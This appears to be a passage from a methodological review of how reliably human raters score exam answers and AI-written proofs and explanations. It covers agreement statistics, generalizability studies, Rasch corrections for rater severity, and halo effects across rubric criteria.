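Testing organizations also judge the raters as a group. In another ETS case study, staff investigated when agreement with the reference scores fell below .80, or agreement between raters fell below .75, as measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores. ETS warns that simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because they depend heavily on the number of points on the scale and how often raters use each one. For example, suppose raters give 20% of answers a 0, 60% a 1, and 20% a 2. Two raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would still be within one point of each other 92% of the time.

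In Massachusetts, as of September 2025, a computer gives essays in grades 3–8 their first score, and people check 10% of them. Every grade 10 essay gets one score from a computer and one from a person. Massachusetts DESE says the system learns from thousands of essays that trained people have scored. It can presumably learn their shared biases as well.

None of these steps reliably catches an error that everyone makes. A third rater sees a response only if the first two disagree, and the reference scores don't help if the experts who set them made the same mistake. Massachusetts's daily sets consisted of responses that at least two people had scored identically or that the state had already approved. In the ETS case studies, staff reviewed any reference-scored response on which too many raters missed the official score, and removed some from the checks because they were too borderline. Selecting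 responses this way makes sense for testing whether a rater has understood the rubric, but it leaves mostly clear cases in the checks, so raters are probably less accurate on ordinary work than their results on the checks suggest.

### What trained raters achieve

At its best, the procedure nearly eliminates differences in severity between raters. In the California science assessment that Brennan analyzed, these differences made up 0.3% of the variance. Kim and colleagues also found that raters contributed little of the variance in scores for children's writing, while about half came from differences between pupils and about 30% from tasks.

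Raters can affect scores much more when they have had less training. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, collected up to 12 texts from each of 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12, with three tasks in each of four genres: persuasive letters, argumentative essays, adventure stories and personal stories. The researchers had the texts retyped so that handwriting couldn't affect the scores. The raters, usually three per text, were student teachers who had only a short training session. They compared each text with an average one worth 100 points, and gave 200 to a text that seemed twice as good.

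| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Pupils' general writing skill | 10% |
| Difficulty of genres | 11% |
| Pupils doing better in some genres than others | 4% |
| Difficulty of tasks within a genre | 2% |
| Pupils doing better on some tasks than others within a genre | 19% |
| Raters' severity on a task | 18% |
| Everything else, including raters ranking the pupils differently | 36% |

The student teachers rated individual texts fairly reliably. Across the 12 tasks, the average reliability ranged from .49 to .68 for a single rater and from .73 to .86 for three raters together. But one score was a very poor measure of the pupil. The components in the table imply a generalizability coefficient of about .15 for one rater's score on one text, and having 12 people rate the same text would raise it only to .28. Bouwer and colleagues estimated that ranking the pupils with a coefficient of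 .70 would take 12 texts with two raters each. Judging pupils against a fixed standard with the same reliability would take 24 texts, spread over six genres, with three raters each.

Experience made little difference. Teachers with at least five years' experience also rated the persuasive letters. Rater severity accounted for 18% of the variance in their scores, compared with 24% in the student teachers' scores, while pupils' skill accounted for 17.5%, compared with 14.7%.

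Other studies also find that scores measure a text more reliably than they measure its writer. In *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, two readers' scores for the same piece of coursework correlated at .70. The average score over two pieces had a reliability of only .54, which implies a correlation of about .37 between scores on the two pieces. This estimate is conservative because the two assignments could be quite different.

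*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* allows the same comparison for human and AI raters. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two emails for an experimental version of the Advanced Placement Chinese exam. Two trained people and seven AI models scored every piece.

| Texts and raters | Two raters, same text | One rater, one text, as a measure of the writer |
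|---|---|---|
| California science tasks, people | .84 | .32 |
| Coursework, people | .70 | about .37 |
| Chinese stories, people | .75 | .57 |
| Chinese emails, people | .85 | .54 |
| Chinese stories, model raters | .54 | .39 |
| Chinese emails, model raters | .65 | .29 |

The human raters agreed more closely on the emails than on the stories, but the emails were, if anything, a slightly worse measure of how well a student wrote. An examiner who dropped the stories because raters disagreed about them would have gained nothing. Someone auditing AI models could make the same mistake by choosing the questions on which raters agree most.

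The overall gap between people and model raters (.81 against .71) may not hold for current models, because the study used older ones, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for mixed panels are probably more durable. One person and two model raters gave more reliable scores than three model raters. But on the emails, one person and two model raters did worse than one person and one model rater, because a plain average gave the two model raters, which were less consistent, two-thirds of the weight. Under the usual D-study formulas, adding raters always helps, but the formulas assume that the new raters are as good as the old ones.

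### Which raters are accurate, and which answers are hard to score

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so checks against expert scores are more informative. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analyzed 644,670 such checks from English tests that about 1.7 million students in 11 American states and territories took in 2017. The 1,329 raters scored short answers from 0 to 2, and the answers with expert scores were mixed in so that they didn't stand out.

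On average, a rater's score was 0.15 points away from the experts' score. Since a typical error on this scale is one point, about 85% of the scores must have matched exactly. Palermo found that lasting differences between raters explained 3% of the variance in accuracy, differences between questions another 3%, and differences between raters' teams less than 1%. Differences in how hard the responses were to score explained 22%. The remaining 71% includes momentary lapses and cases where one rater had trouble with a response that others found easy.

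Raters' experience, degrees and current teaching jobs had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Their results on the qualifying test predicted it only weakly. Raters who had given a score two points off while qualifying, and had passed only on their other set, later made errors that were 0.02 points larger on average. Earlier research that Palermo reviews found that qualifying tests are generally unreliable because they are so short, which may explain why the results weren't more predictive.

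Palermo suggests that states should reconsider rules that require experienced raters or teachers, since the rules raise costs and may not improve the scores. Palermo works for Measurement Incorporated, which has an interest in that conclusion, though the Dutch comparison of teachers and student teachers also supports it. All of Palermo's raters had a four-year degree, had trained on the questions and had passed the test. A developer therefore can't infer that people without such preparation would do equally well, or that rating explanations of physics requires no knowledge of physics.

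The responses that were hard to score had more sophisticated vocabulary and more varied sentences. Those with capitalization errors, confused homophones (such as "their" for "there") or many vague words were easier to score. Perhaps a weak answer is easier to recognize when it is badly written. If so, AI explanations should be harder to score than most pupils' answers, because a model rarely misspells anything, even when its reasoning is wrong. This extrapolates from schoolchildren's writing, where text features, grade level and question type together explained only 13% of the differences between responses.

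Raters were also more accurate on research questions than on writing questions. Each research question had its own rubric specifying what a full answer had to contain, whereas the writing questions shared generic rubrics. Palermo thinks the generic rubrics probably made scoring harder, but notes that writing quality may be more subjective than the use of evidence. The study can't separate the two explanations.

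### From pupils' answers to AI explanations

A developer who rewards single explanations needs raters to agree about the same text. Trained exam raters' scores correlate at about .70 to .85 when they score the same answer. An auditor who compares whole models needs scores that are consistent across questions, and will probably need many questions to get them. Raters could agree more closely on some AI explanations than on exam answers, since whether a step of arithmetic is valid is less a matter of taste than whether a story is good. But there are also reasons to expect worse results.

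Exam raters prepare for each question separately, which is practical because thousands of pupils answer the same question. In Massachusetts, the contractor scored 1,800 responses per question just to try the question out. Developers who collect ratings for training often want explanations of as many different questions as possible, so they can't write a rubric and choose a dozen anchor responses for each one. They will probably have to use a generic rubric, which may make the ratings somewhat less accurate. An auditor with a fixed set of questions can reuse question-specific rubrics and anchor responses for every new model.

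Exam raters also know what a right answer looks like. When two of them disagree, it is usually because they draw the line between a 2 and a 3 in different places, so averaging their scores is reasonable. Raters of explanations can also disagree because one of them missed a flaw, which was the cause of most disagreements about the AI-written proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' collection. In that case, averaging a correct score with a mistaken one produces another wrong score.

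A majority vote can miss a subtle flaw more often than a single grader would. Suppose each of three graders has a 40% chance of noticing the flaw, independently of the others. There is a 78% chance that at least one notices it, but only a 35% chance that a majority does. For errors like this, it would be better for any grader who objects to point to the faulty step, and for someone to then check the objection. Exam boards already do something similar when raters discuss a response, but a rule that triggers a third score only when two scores are more than a point apart would miss many of the cases that matter.

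Reference-scored responses have a related weakness. If experts choose them from real explanations and all miss a flaw, the key will list the flawed reasoning as sound, and raters who also miss the flaw will look accurate. A planted error avoids this, because whoever planted it knows it is there.

The largest difference is that a model can be optimized against thousands of its own scores, while each pupil gets few to learn from. Teachers learn what examiners reward and coach their pupils to provide it, but this is slow. Even so, ETS warns that the way people answer can change over time and make some anchor responses obsolete, and staff in one of its case studies reviewed them every quarter. A model in training could change much faster, and in whatever direction the raters reward. Raters could then keep passing checks based on the model's early explanations while making new mistakes on its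 current ones, so a developer would have to keep adding reference-scored responses from the latest version of the model.

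## How far raters of AI explanations agree

Agreement among people who rate AI explanations ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance. Much of this variation comes from what raters are asked, and it can appear even when the same people judge the same texts.

### Experts grading AI proofs

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on research-level mathematics problems that call for a proof. Normally the mathematician who wrote a problem graded the proofs. To check the grading, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. The grading form included eight yes-or-no marks. The table shows how often the two graders in a pair gave the same mark, leaving out cases where either chose "not sure" or "not applicable".

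| Mark | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|
| Right end result | 93.7% |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
| Usefulness | 75.9% |
| Made-up facts or references | 74.4% |
| Misunderstood concept | 74.0% |
| Error in a calculation | 70.4% |
| Insight | 68.9% |
| Error in the logic | 66.7% |

The graders also scored overall progress from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 56% of pairs and came within one point in 90%. Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches, was .40. Its formula is

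$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that would arise if each grader gave out the same mix of scores at random. Here $p_e$ works out at about 27%, so the graders got 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The .75 that ETS used as a warning level for exam raters isn't directly comparable, because it refers to quadratic weighted kappa, which is more forgiving of near misses. Judging from the shares of exact and near matches, the weighted version for these mathematicians would be somewhere between about .35 and .75, so they probably agreed less than well-trained exam raters do.

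Correcting for chance agreement could also change the order of the error types in the table. Suppose graders marked incorrect logic in 40% of the proofs and a calculation error in 20%. (In the benchmark's main results, one model had logical errors in 42% of its answers, and other kinds of error stayed below 20%.) Chance alone would then produce 52% agreement on logic and 68% on calculation. The kappas would be about .31 for logic and only .08 for calculation, even though raw agreement on calculation was higher. Graders can disagree about calculation errors, even though whether a calculation is right is hardly a matter of opinion, because they have to find the mistake first and then decide whether to call it a calculation error, a conceptual error or bad logic.

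Schmitt and colleagues found that some of the disagreement arose because the second grader sometimes didn't know that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies, and so marked a sound proof as wrong. They expect this to happen less with the usual graders, who know their own problems better. If so, the benchmark's actual scores are more reliable than the 144 pairs suggest.

Experts agree more when they only have to say whether a proof is correct. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, 13 judges did this. Pairs of judges graded about 500 of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct, so chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about .80. The problems were also easier to grade, because they came from mathematics competitions, often with an official solution, and the guidelines specified which omissions were acceptable. Asking for more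 detailed judgments seems to lower agreement quickly. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics pilot, annotators agreed about twice as often on whether a solution contained an error as on where the first error was.

The judges may have been less independent than the 90.4% suggests. After the first several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges an AI-written summary of each proof that pointed out possible problems. They checked whether this had pulled the judges towards the AI model's verdicts and found no significant change. But that check wouldn't reveal whether reading the same list of suspected flaws made two judges more likely to catch and miss the same errors. The experts in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) could also consult an AI model's judgment before choosing their grade.

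### Settling disagreements

For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The grading took over 1,000 hours, or about three-quarters of an hour per proof.

The third expert's decision could matter a lot even when the first two experts' scores were close. On the QEDBench scale, a proof with one small oversight gets 0.9, which is a pass, while a proof with one isolated error gets 0.75, which is not. Two experts who find the same gap can therefore disagree about whether the proof passes.

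In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, five experts graded proofs from 0 to 7. Two of them independently graded more than 40% of the proofs and discussed any grades that differed by more than a point. Dekoninck and colleagues instead had a coordinator review disagreements and improve the instructions where possible. This had limited success, because clearer instructions couldn't stop judges from overlooking errors.

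Adjudication and discussion probably make the final scores more accurate, but they make agreement figures harder to interpret. If two experts discuss a proof until they agree, their agreement afterwards is weak evidence of how often two new experts would agree. An auditor who wants to know the reliability of the ratings should keep the scores from before the discussion.

### Three tasks called faithfulness

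Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation reflects what led a model to its answer. Researchers also use the word for other properties, some of which are much easier to judge.

Raters can agree closely on whether a text matches a source. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studied systems that look up documents and answer questions from them. Two experts independently read 50 answers along with the retrieved passages. They were told not to use outside knowledge, and scored each answer from 0 (the passages support none of its claims) to 1 (they support all of them). The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was .96, and the experts' scores were within 0.1 of each other for 80% of the answers. *ragR* (2026) also reports near-perfect agreement between two annotators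 on a set of measures that includes faithfulness to the retrieved passages.

"Faithful" can also mean that the answer follows from the reasoning trace. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They call a response faithful if the trace's conclusion matches the final answer, and they say explicitly that this is weaker than reflecting the model's internal process. For example, a response is unfaithful if the trace concludes that the right side of an object faces the camera but the answer picks the left side. Three model raters agreed closely in these judgments. On two sets of questions, all three gave the same verdict on 92% and 94% of the responses, and pairwise kappas ranged from .82 to .90. People would probably find the comparison easy too.

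Agreement was much lower when Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, asked people to rate reasoning about photographs. One question asked whether there were any kittens beside a piece of bread, on the side away from a knife. Raters judged whether the reasoning was faithful to the image and complete. Two of six annotators independently scored each of 198 responses from nine models. Spearman's correlation, which compares how two raters rank the responses, was .44 for faithfulness, .42 for completeness and .67 for whether the answer was correct.

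The .96 and the .44 are different statistics, so the gap between them is somewhat misleading. Levy and colleagues also report a Kendall's correlation of .67, which is based on how often two raters put a pair of answers in the same order. If the scores followed a normal distribution, that would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about .86. This is still far from .44, but part of the difference comes from the choice of responses. Sousa and colleagues deliberately included many that a model rater had placed in the middle of the scale, where people are most likely to disagree. Their annotators could agree completely on clear cases. For example, both gave a zero to a 13,000-word trace that kept reversing itself and never reached a conclusion.

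If we treat .44 as the generalizability coefficient of a single rating, averaging five raters' scores would raise it to about .80. A developer could get consistent scores for this kind of faithfulness by paying for five ratings of each explanation instead of one. But the raters would still be judging how well the reasoning fits the image, and the model could have reached its answer some other way.

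### Does agreement depend on what raters can check?

The results so far suggest that raters agree when the criterion lets them check an explanation against something in front of them. A grader can compare a proof's end result with the known answer, and an annotator can compare a claim with a passage. Raters judging insight have no such reference. Several results don't fit this account neatly, but they help to refine it.

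In Shen and colleagues' study, two experts agreed closely about faithfulness even though they couldn't observe the models' internal reasoning. Their kappas ranged from .81 to .97 across four subject areas. Those figures describe the final labels, which the experts reached by working alone, discussing any case where they disagreed or lacked confidence, checking each other's labels, and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. A procedure like that will produce high agreement on almost any question. The experts also relied on signs in the text, and two people can agree that a step is missing without knowing anything about the model's internals. For raters to agree, they need a rule they can check, but that rule can be a poor measure of the property they are judging.

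Sousa and colleagues' correlation of .67 between two annotators for answer correctness is compatible with quite good agreement, although it looks low given that the annotators could see the right answer on their screens. Correlations depend on how much the rated items vary. Suppose 80% of the answers were right, and the two annotators simply marked each answer right or wrong and gave the same verdict 90% of the time. The correlation between them would be only .69. Kappa has a similar weakness. *ragR* includes an experiment in which one annotator judged every statement to be supported, and kappa is then zero however often the other annotator agrees.

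Disagreement over AI-written summaries is harder to explain away. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed scores from 1 to 7 that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles. Summaries are not quite explanations, because they restate an article and don't give reasons for an answer. But rating their factual accuracy closely resembles the source-matching task on which Levy and colleagues' experts agreed so well. Of the summaries, 371 had scores from at least two raters. Quadratic weighted kappa was .50 for factual accuracy, .48 for coverage of the article's content, .47 for overall quality and .31 for coherence.

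Accuracy had the highest agreement of the four, as the simple explanation predicts, but a kappa of .50 is low for something that raters could look up. One reason is that most scores were high, with many 7s, which tends to lower kappa. The scoring rules may be another. A summary with no inaccuracies could get a 7, but one with even a small detail that wasn't in the article could get at most a 5. If only one rater noticed such a detail, the two scores would differ by at least two points. On accuracy, 23% of the pairs were more than a point apart. The raters could check every claim, but only by searching a whole article. Levy and colleagues' experts had less to search, at least for the one-sentence answers used in much of that study.

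Search may also explain the mathematicians' results. A grader can confirm an end result with one comparison, but has to check every calculation to confirm that a proof has no calculation errors. Schmitt and colleagues found that the mistakes in AI models' proofs tend to be few and well hidden, for instance behind a claim that a crucial false step follows from a "well-known result". A grader who doesn't recognize the result has to look it up, trust it or reject it, so the same criterion can be harder for one grader to check than for another.

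Raters may not even agree on which claims they can check. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded 212 items from claims that an AI agent had made while measuring quantum devices. This evidence is also indirect, since the claims were mostly about the devices and not the agent's reasons. The first expert ruled 24 items unverifiable and the second ruled 51, but they agreed on only 8, when about 6 would be expected by chance. The first expert marked as correct 32 of the 51 items that the second had ruled unverifiable. On the 145 items that both graded, they gave the same grade 64.8% of the time, below the 70% that the researchers had predicted.

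Raters tend to agree closely when the instructions call for a comparison they know how to make and can make quickly. Developers can often write such instructions. For example, asking "Does the final answer match the last line of the reasoning?" instead of "Is the reasoning faithful?" would probably raise agreement, but the scores would then measure only whether the answer matches that line.

Even when a rule is clear, graders can agree for the wrong reason. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading facts extracted from text, notes that graders sometimes agree because they have all misunderstood a guideline in the same way. It also gives an example of low agreement, in which 11 of 12 grades for facts extracted from a professional code of ethics were between 7 and 10. The other was a 3, from a grader who had noticed that the extracted fact left out an obligation in the original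 sentence. That grade caused most of the drop in the agreement statistic, but it seems to have been the most careful of the 12.

### Correcting for severity with the Rasch model

Agreement figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in severity, meaning how harshly each rater scores. In *Journey Before Destination* (2025), two annotators examined 300 reasoning traces step by step, and both marked an average of 0.6 steps per trace as unfaithful to the image. They were about equally strict, but they may have marked different steps. Two raters could also rank every trace identically and still disagree on every score because one is harsher. A generalizability study (G-study) would estimate how much raters vary in severity, while a many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and corrects the scores for it.

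Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the model in which $P_k$ is the probability that text $n$ gets score $k$ on quality $i$ from rater $j$:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \rho_j - \delta_i - \tau_{jk}.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is how good the text is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on that quality, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ is the rater's reluctance to raise a score from $k-1$ to $k$. A rater who avoids both ends of the scale has widely spread thresholds.

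For example, suppose that $\theta_n - \delta_i - \tau_{jk}$ is 0.5 for the step from 4 to 5. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1, or a 73% probability of choosing 5 over 4. A harsh rater with a severity of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, or a 50% probability. After fitting the model to many scores, a researcher can estimate $\theta_n$ for each text as if equally severe raters had scored all of them.

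The 15 raters differed noticeably. Three were fairly lenient with most systems and three were fairly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Correcting for these differences changed which systems ranked highest. T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average of the AI models, and another model trained on examples came second. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both of them and above the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored the higher-ranked of the two, which had lowered its raw average.

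This ranking is weak evidence that the human-feedback models were better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried a simpler model with no terms for raters, and it also moved one of the human-feedback models up to second place, so the rater correction wasn't responsible for the whole change. They also fitted the Rasch model separately to each system's summaries, because they couldn't estimate a single model for all the systems. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so comparing results across systems requires an extra assumption. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept, but it does show that a ranking of AI systems can depend on how the analyst accounts for raters.

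The model also needs raters whose work overlaps. Suppose Ann and Bob score only the explanations from one AI system, Carla and Dev score only those from another, and Carla and Dev give higher scores. The second system may be better, or Carla and Dev may be more lenient. The formula can't distinguish the two, because adding the same number to $\theta_n$ for all the second system's explanations and to $\rho_j$ for both of its raters leaves $\theta_n - \rho_j$ unchanged. Collecting more scores in the same way wouldn't help, but having Ann and Carla score some of the same explanations would, since any consistent difference between their scores must come from the raters. Many of the news summaries had only one rater, but enough had several to connect the raters with each other.

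The correction does not remove bias that all the raters share, because the model estimates each rater's severity only by comparison with the other raters. If they all overrate a fluent explanation by the same amount, the model adds that amount to $\theta_n$.

Adjusting for rater severity can also distort scores when some raters find more flaws than others. Suppose one of three experts spots hidden errors that the other two miss. That expert gives lower scores on average, so the model treats the expert as severe and raises the estimated quality of everything the expert scored, including the flawed explanations. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme raters for review, which could single out the most careful person on the panel. A developer could tell harsh raters from careful ones by including some explanations with planted errors and some known to be sound, since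 harsh raters would mark down the sound ones too.

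## How an overall impression spreads to separate ratings

Developers and auditors who want to know what is wrong with an explanation, as well as how good it is, can ask raters to score qualities such as correctness, logic, completeness and clarity. Several scores are more informative than one only if raters judge each quality separately, and psychologists have doubted for over a century that people do.

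### True and illusory halo

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reviewed a 1915 study in which raters had judged men on traits such as intelligence, industry and technical skill. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) recounts that he noticed the ratings were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". The evenness was suspicious because one would expect some of these traits to go together much more than others. Thorndike concluded that raters tended to think of a person as rather good or rather inferior in general, and that this feeling influenced every rating, an effect he called a halo.

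High correlations between ratings don't alone prove a halo effect, because good qualities often do go together. A student with good ideas may also be good at organizing them. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) calls this real overlap "true halo" and similarity caused by biased judgment "illusory halo." If a rater's scores for logic and clarity correlate at .7, they look the same whether the two qualities really are that closely related or the real correlation is .3 and bias has badly distorted the scores.

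Raters may also be fairly insensitive to how strongly qualities are actually correlated. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in this actual correlation, called true halo. The correlations between their ratings differed reliably only when the differences in true halo were extreme.

### One trait per rater

To separate the two kinds of halo, researchers need scores that one rater's overall impression could not have linked. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) obtained such scores by having different people score each trait. They used 2,000 student responses to a seventh-grade writing task and groups of 40 raters at Pearson, a testing company. Four groups each scored a different trait from 0 to 3: development of ideas, organization, voice (roughly, the writer's style), and conventions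 such as spelling and grammar. A fifth group scored all four traits. Two randomly chosen raters from each group scored each response, and the researchers added their scores.

| Traits | Correlation with separate raters | Correlation with the same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
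| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

Every correlation was higher when the same people scored both traits, and the average rose from .54 to .67. Random error lowers correlations, but it can't explain the lower figures in the first column because the separate raters agreed with each other slightly better. Two raters' scores for the same trait correlated at .47 to .55 when they scored only that trait, and at .39 to .49 when they scored all four. The loss of agreement was small, with the share of exact matches falling by no more than three percentage points on any trait.

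Much of the overlap between traits was real. Lai and colleagues estimated how strongly separately scored traits would correlate without random error, and got .99 for organization and voice and .62 to .87 for the other pairs. They concluded that the scores distinguished at most two qualities, conventions and everything else.

The experiment's main weakness is that Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to groups at random. Among the raters who scored only development, 85% were under 60, compared with 40% of those who scored everything. All the groups had the same training procedure and scored the same essays, and it isn't obvious why older raters would be more prone to halo, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

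One check doesn't depend on comparing groups. Among the raters who scored everything, the scores for organization and voice correlated at .75. Given how far these raters agreed with each other, a pair's total had a reliability of about .65 for organization and .56 for voice. If the errors in the two totals were independent, the correlation couldn't exceed

$$\sqrt{.65 \times .56} = .60,$$

even if organization and voice were exactly the same thing. So the two scores must have shared some of their errors. Halo would cause that, but so would severity, because a lenient pair gives an essay higher scores on every trait. Halo is probably the larger cause, since the raters had all trained to a common standard, but the published correlations can't settle how much each contributed.

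The design also can't detect halo that all raters share. Someone who scores only organization still sees the spelling mistakes. If everyone marks down the organization of badly spelled essays, scores for organization and conventions will correlate even with separate raters, and researchers using the design will count that correlation as true halo. Lai and colleagues found a common factor in the scores from the separate groups, which they thought odd. It could be general writing ability, or each group could have been reacting to qualities it wasn't supposed to score.

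### Adding spelling mistakes

To test for shared halo, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021, *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*) made two versions of each of four essays by secondary school students learning English. The versions differed only in spelling and punctuation, with about one error per 100 words in one and seven in the other. Each of 51 trainee teachers rated all four essays, two with few errors and two with many.

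The extra errors lowered the average score for spelling and punctuation by 1.4 points on a four-point scale, as they should have. They also lowered the scores for grammar by 0.6 points, vocabulary by 0.4, paragraph organization and task completion by 0.3 each, and support for arguments by 0.2. Only the score for the introduction and conclusion showed no clear effect, but it fell too in a second experiment with 66 trainees.

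Some of this may be reasonable, because the added errors included missing full stops and wrong capital letters, which a teacher could count as bad grammar. But a misspelled word doesn't weaken the evidence for an argument.

In the second experiment, Jansen and colleagues warned 30 of the trainees that spelling errors strongly influence how teachers assess texts. They told the other 36 only to judge in a balanced and fair way. The warning reduced the halo effect on three of the six scales that spelling shouldn't affect: support for arguments, vocabulary and task completion. The evidence is strong only for support for arguments. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the expected direction, and the results for vocabulary and task completion would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. The warning had no clear effect on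 grammar, where the halo effect was largest.

Halo can also raise scores. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2010 experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn in which raters gave a text with good grammar and spelling good marks for content, although it didn't cover the required content. Inflated scores are probably the more common danger with AI explanations, since models make few spelling mistakes. Other qualities can also affect separate ratings. Hosking and colleagues, for instance, found that annotators marked off-topic answers from language models as less factual.

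### Halo from the rubric itself

A rubric's design can also make scores too similar. Humphry and Heldsinger studied a rubric for stories by students in Western Australia. Like most rubrics, it was a grid with the same number of levels for every criterion. They argue that designers choose this layout for convenience, and that raters may not be able to distinguish as many levels of one quality as of another. If a criterion has more levels than raters can distinguish, they have to invent distinctions and may fall back on their overall impression.

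A grid can also make the descriptions of different criteria overlap. In the Australian rubric, a story reached level 2 for form if it had a beginning and a complication, and level 2 for organization if it had two or more connected ideas. A story that meets the first description almost always meets the second, so a careful rater would have to give many stories the same score on both. Humphry and Heldsinger report that the problem shrank substantially when they redesigned the rubric so that each criterion had its own levels.

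A rubric for AI explanations could easily have the same fault. If level 5 for correctness requires "no errors" and level 5 for logic requires that "every step follows", a single invalid inference rules out a 5 on both. The difference between the two scores couldn't be interpreted until the designer decided whether an invalid inference counts against correctness, logic or both.

The order in which raters score the criteria may also matter. Eleven newly trained Korean raters scored 30 essays on content, organization, vocabulary and language use, seeing one criterion at a time and unable to go back. They scored the essays once in that order, once in reverse, and once in random order. They separated the four criteria more clearly in random order, perhaps because the other two orders always put related criteria, such as content and organization, next to each other. The evidence is weak, partly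 because there were so few raters and the main measure was indirect. It captured how much harsher raters were on some criteria than on others across all the essays, so it could miss a rater who based all four of an essay's scores on a single impression. Two of the eleven raters showed signs of halo in every order.

### Four scores for one explanation

An explanation might reach the right answer in clear prose but rely on an invalid step and leave out part of the argument. On a five-point scale, it deserves a 5 for correctness, a 1 for logic, a 3 for completeness and a 5 for clarity. If the halo effect moves every score 60% of the way towards the rater's overall impression, the resulting scores depend on where that impression comes from.

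| | Correctness | Logic | Completeness | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved scores | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Impression based equally on all four | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Impression based on clarity alone | 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5 | 4.4 |

In the second row, the halo effect leaves the average correct, so a developer who uses the average as a reward loses nothing. But it obscures what is wrong with the explanation. The 2.5 for logic makes a broken argument look only somewhat weak, and ordinary disagreement between raters could easily hide the remaining difference.

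In the third row, the average is wrong too. The rubric was meant to weight the four qualities equally, so one more point of any of them should add 0.25 to the average. With this kind of halo, one more point of clarity adds 0.7, while one more point of logic adds only 0.1. A developer who trained a model on the average would mostly be rewarding clarity.

The essay data show how little a set of scores can reveal beyond the total. We can work out from Lai and colleagues' correlations how well the raters who scored everything agreed with the separate raters, if we give every trait's scores the same spread. The two sets of totals correlate at .78. A teacher who wanted to know whether a student should work on organization or voice would need the difference between those two scores, and for that difference the correlation is

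$$\frac{.65 + .61 - .58 - .56}{\sqrt{2(1 - .75) \times 2(1 - .63)}} = .20.$$

The numerator adds the correlations between the two sets of raters for the same trait (.65 for organization and .61 for voice) and subtracts those for different traits. The denominator adjusts for how much the difference between the two traits' scores varies within each set of raters. Among the six pairs of traits, the highest result is .40, for development and conventions. Halo is only part of the reason the results are so low, since organization and voice were barely distinct even with separate raters. But anyone who used the four scores as a diagnosis would have been relying mostly on noise.

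Trüb and colleagues tested diagnosis more directly by having 200 trainee teachers rate short stories by sixth-graders who were learning English. They had the stories typed but otherwise left them unchanged, and compared the trainees' ratings on nine criteria with those of two trained experts. The trainees' ratings of grammar and syntax for correctness correlated at .50 with the experts'. But when the researchers used the experts' ratings on all nine criteria together to predict the trainees' grammar ratings, the experts' grammar ratings did not make a detectable difference (a standardized coefficient of .10), while their ratings of spelling (.27) and vocabulary (.24) clearly did. The same happened with the complexity of the grammar and with how effectively the story communicated.

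So when a trainee gave a low score for grammar, the pupil's real problem may well have been spelling. The analysis probably exaggerates this somewhat, because the experts' ratings contained some error, and when a predictor is measured imperfectly, related predictors pick up part of its effect. The trainees were mostly inexperienced, and they had rated each text as a whole before scoring the criteria, which may have strengthened their overall impressions. Still, the result shows why a good correlation with experts on one criterion doesn't prove that raters were judging that criterion.

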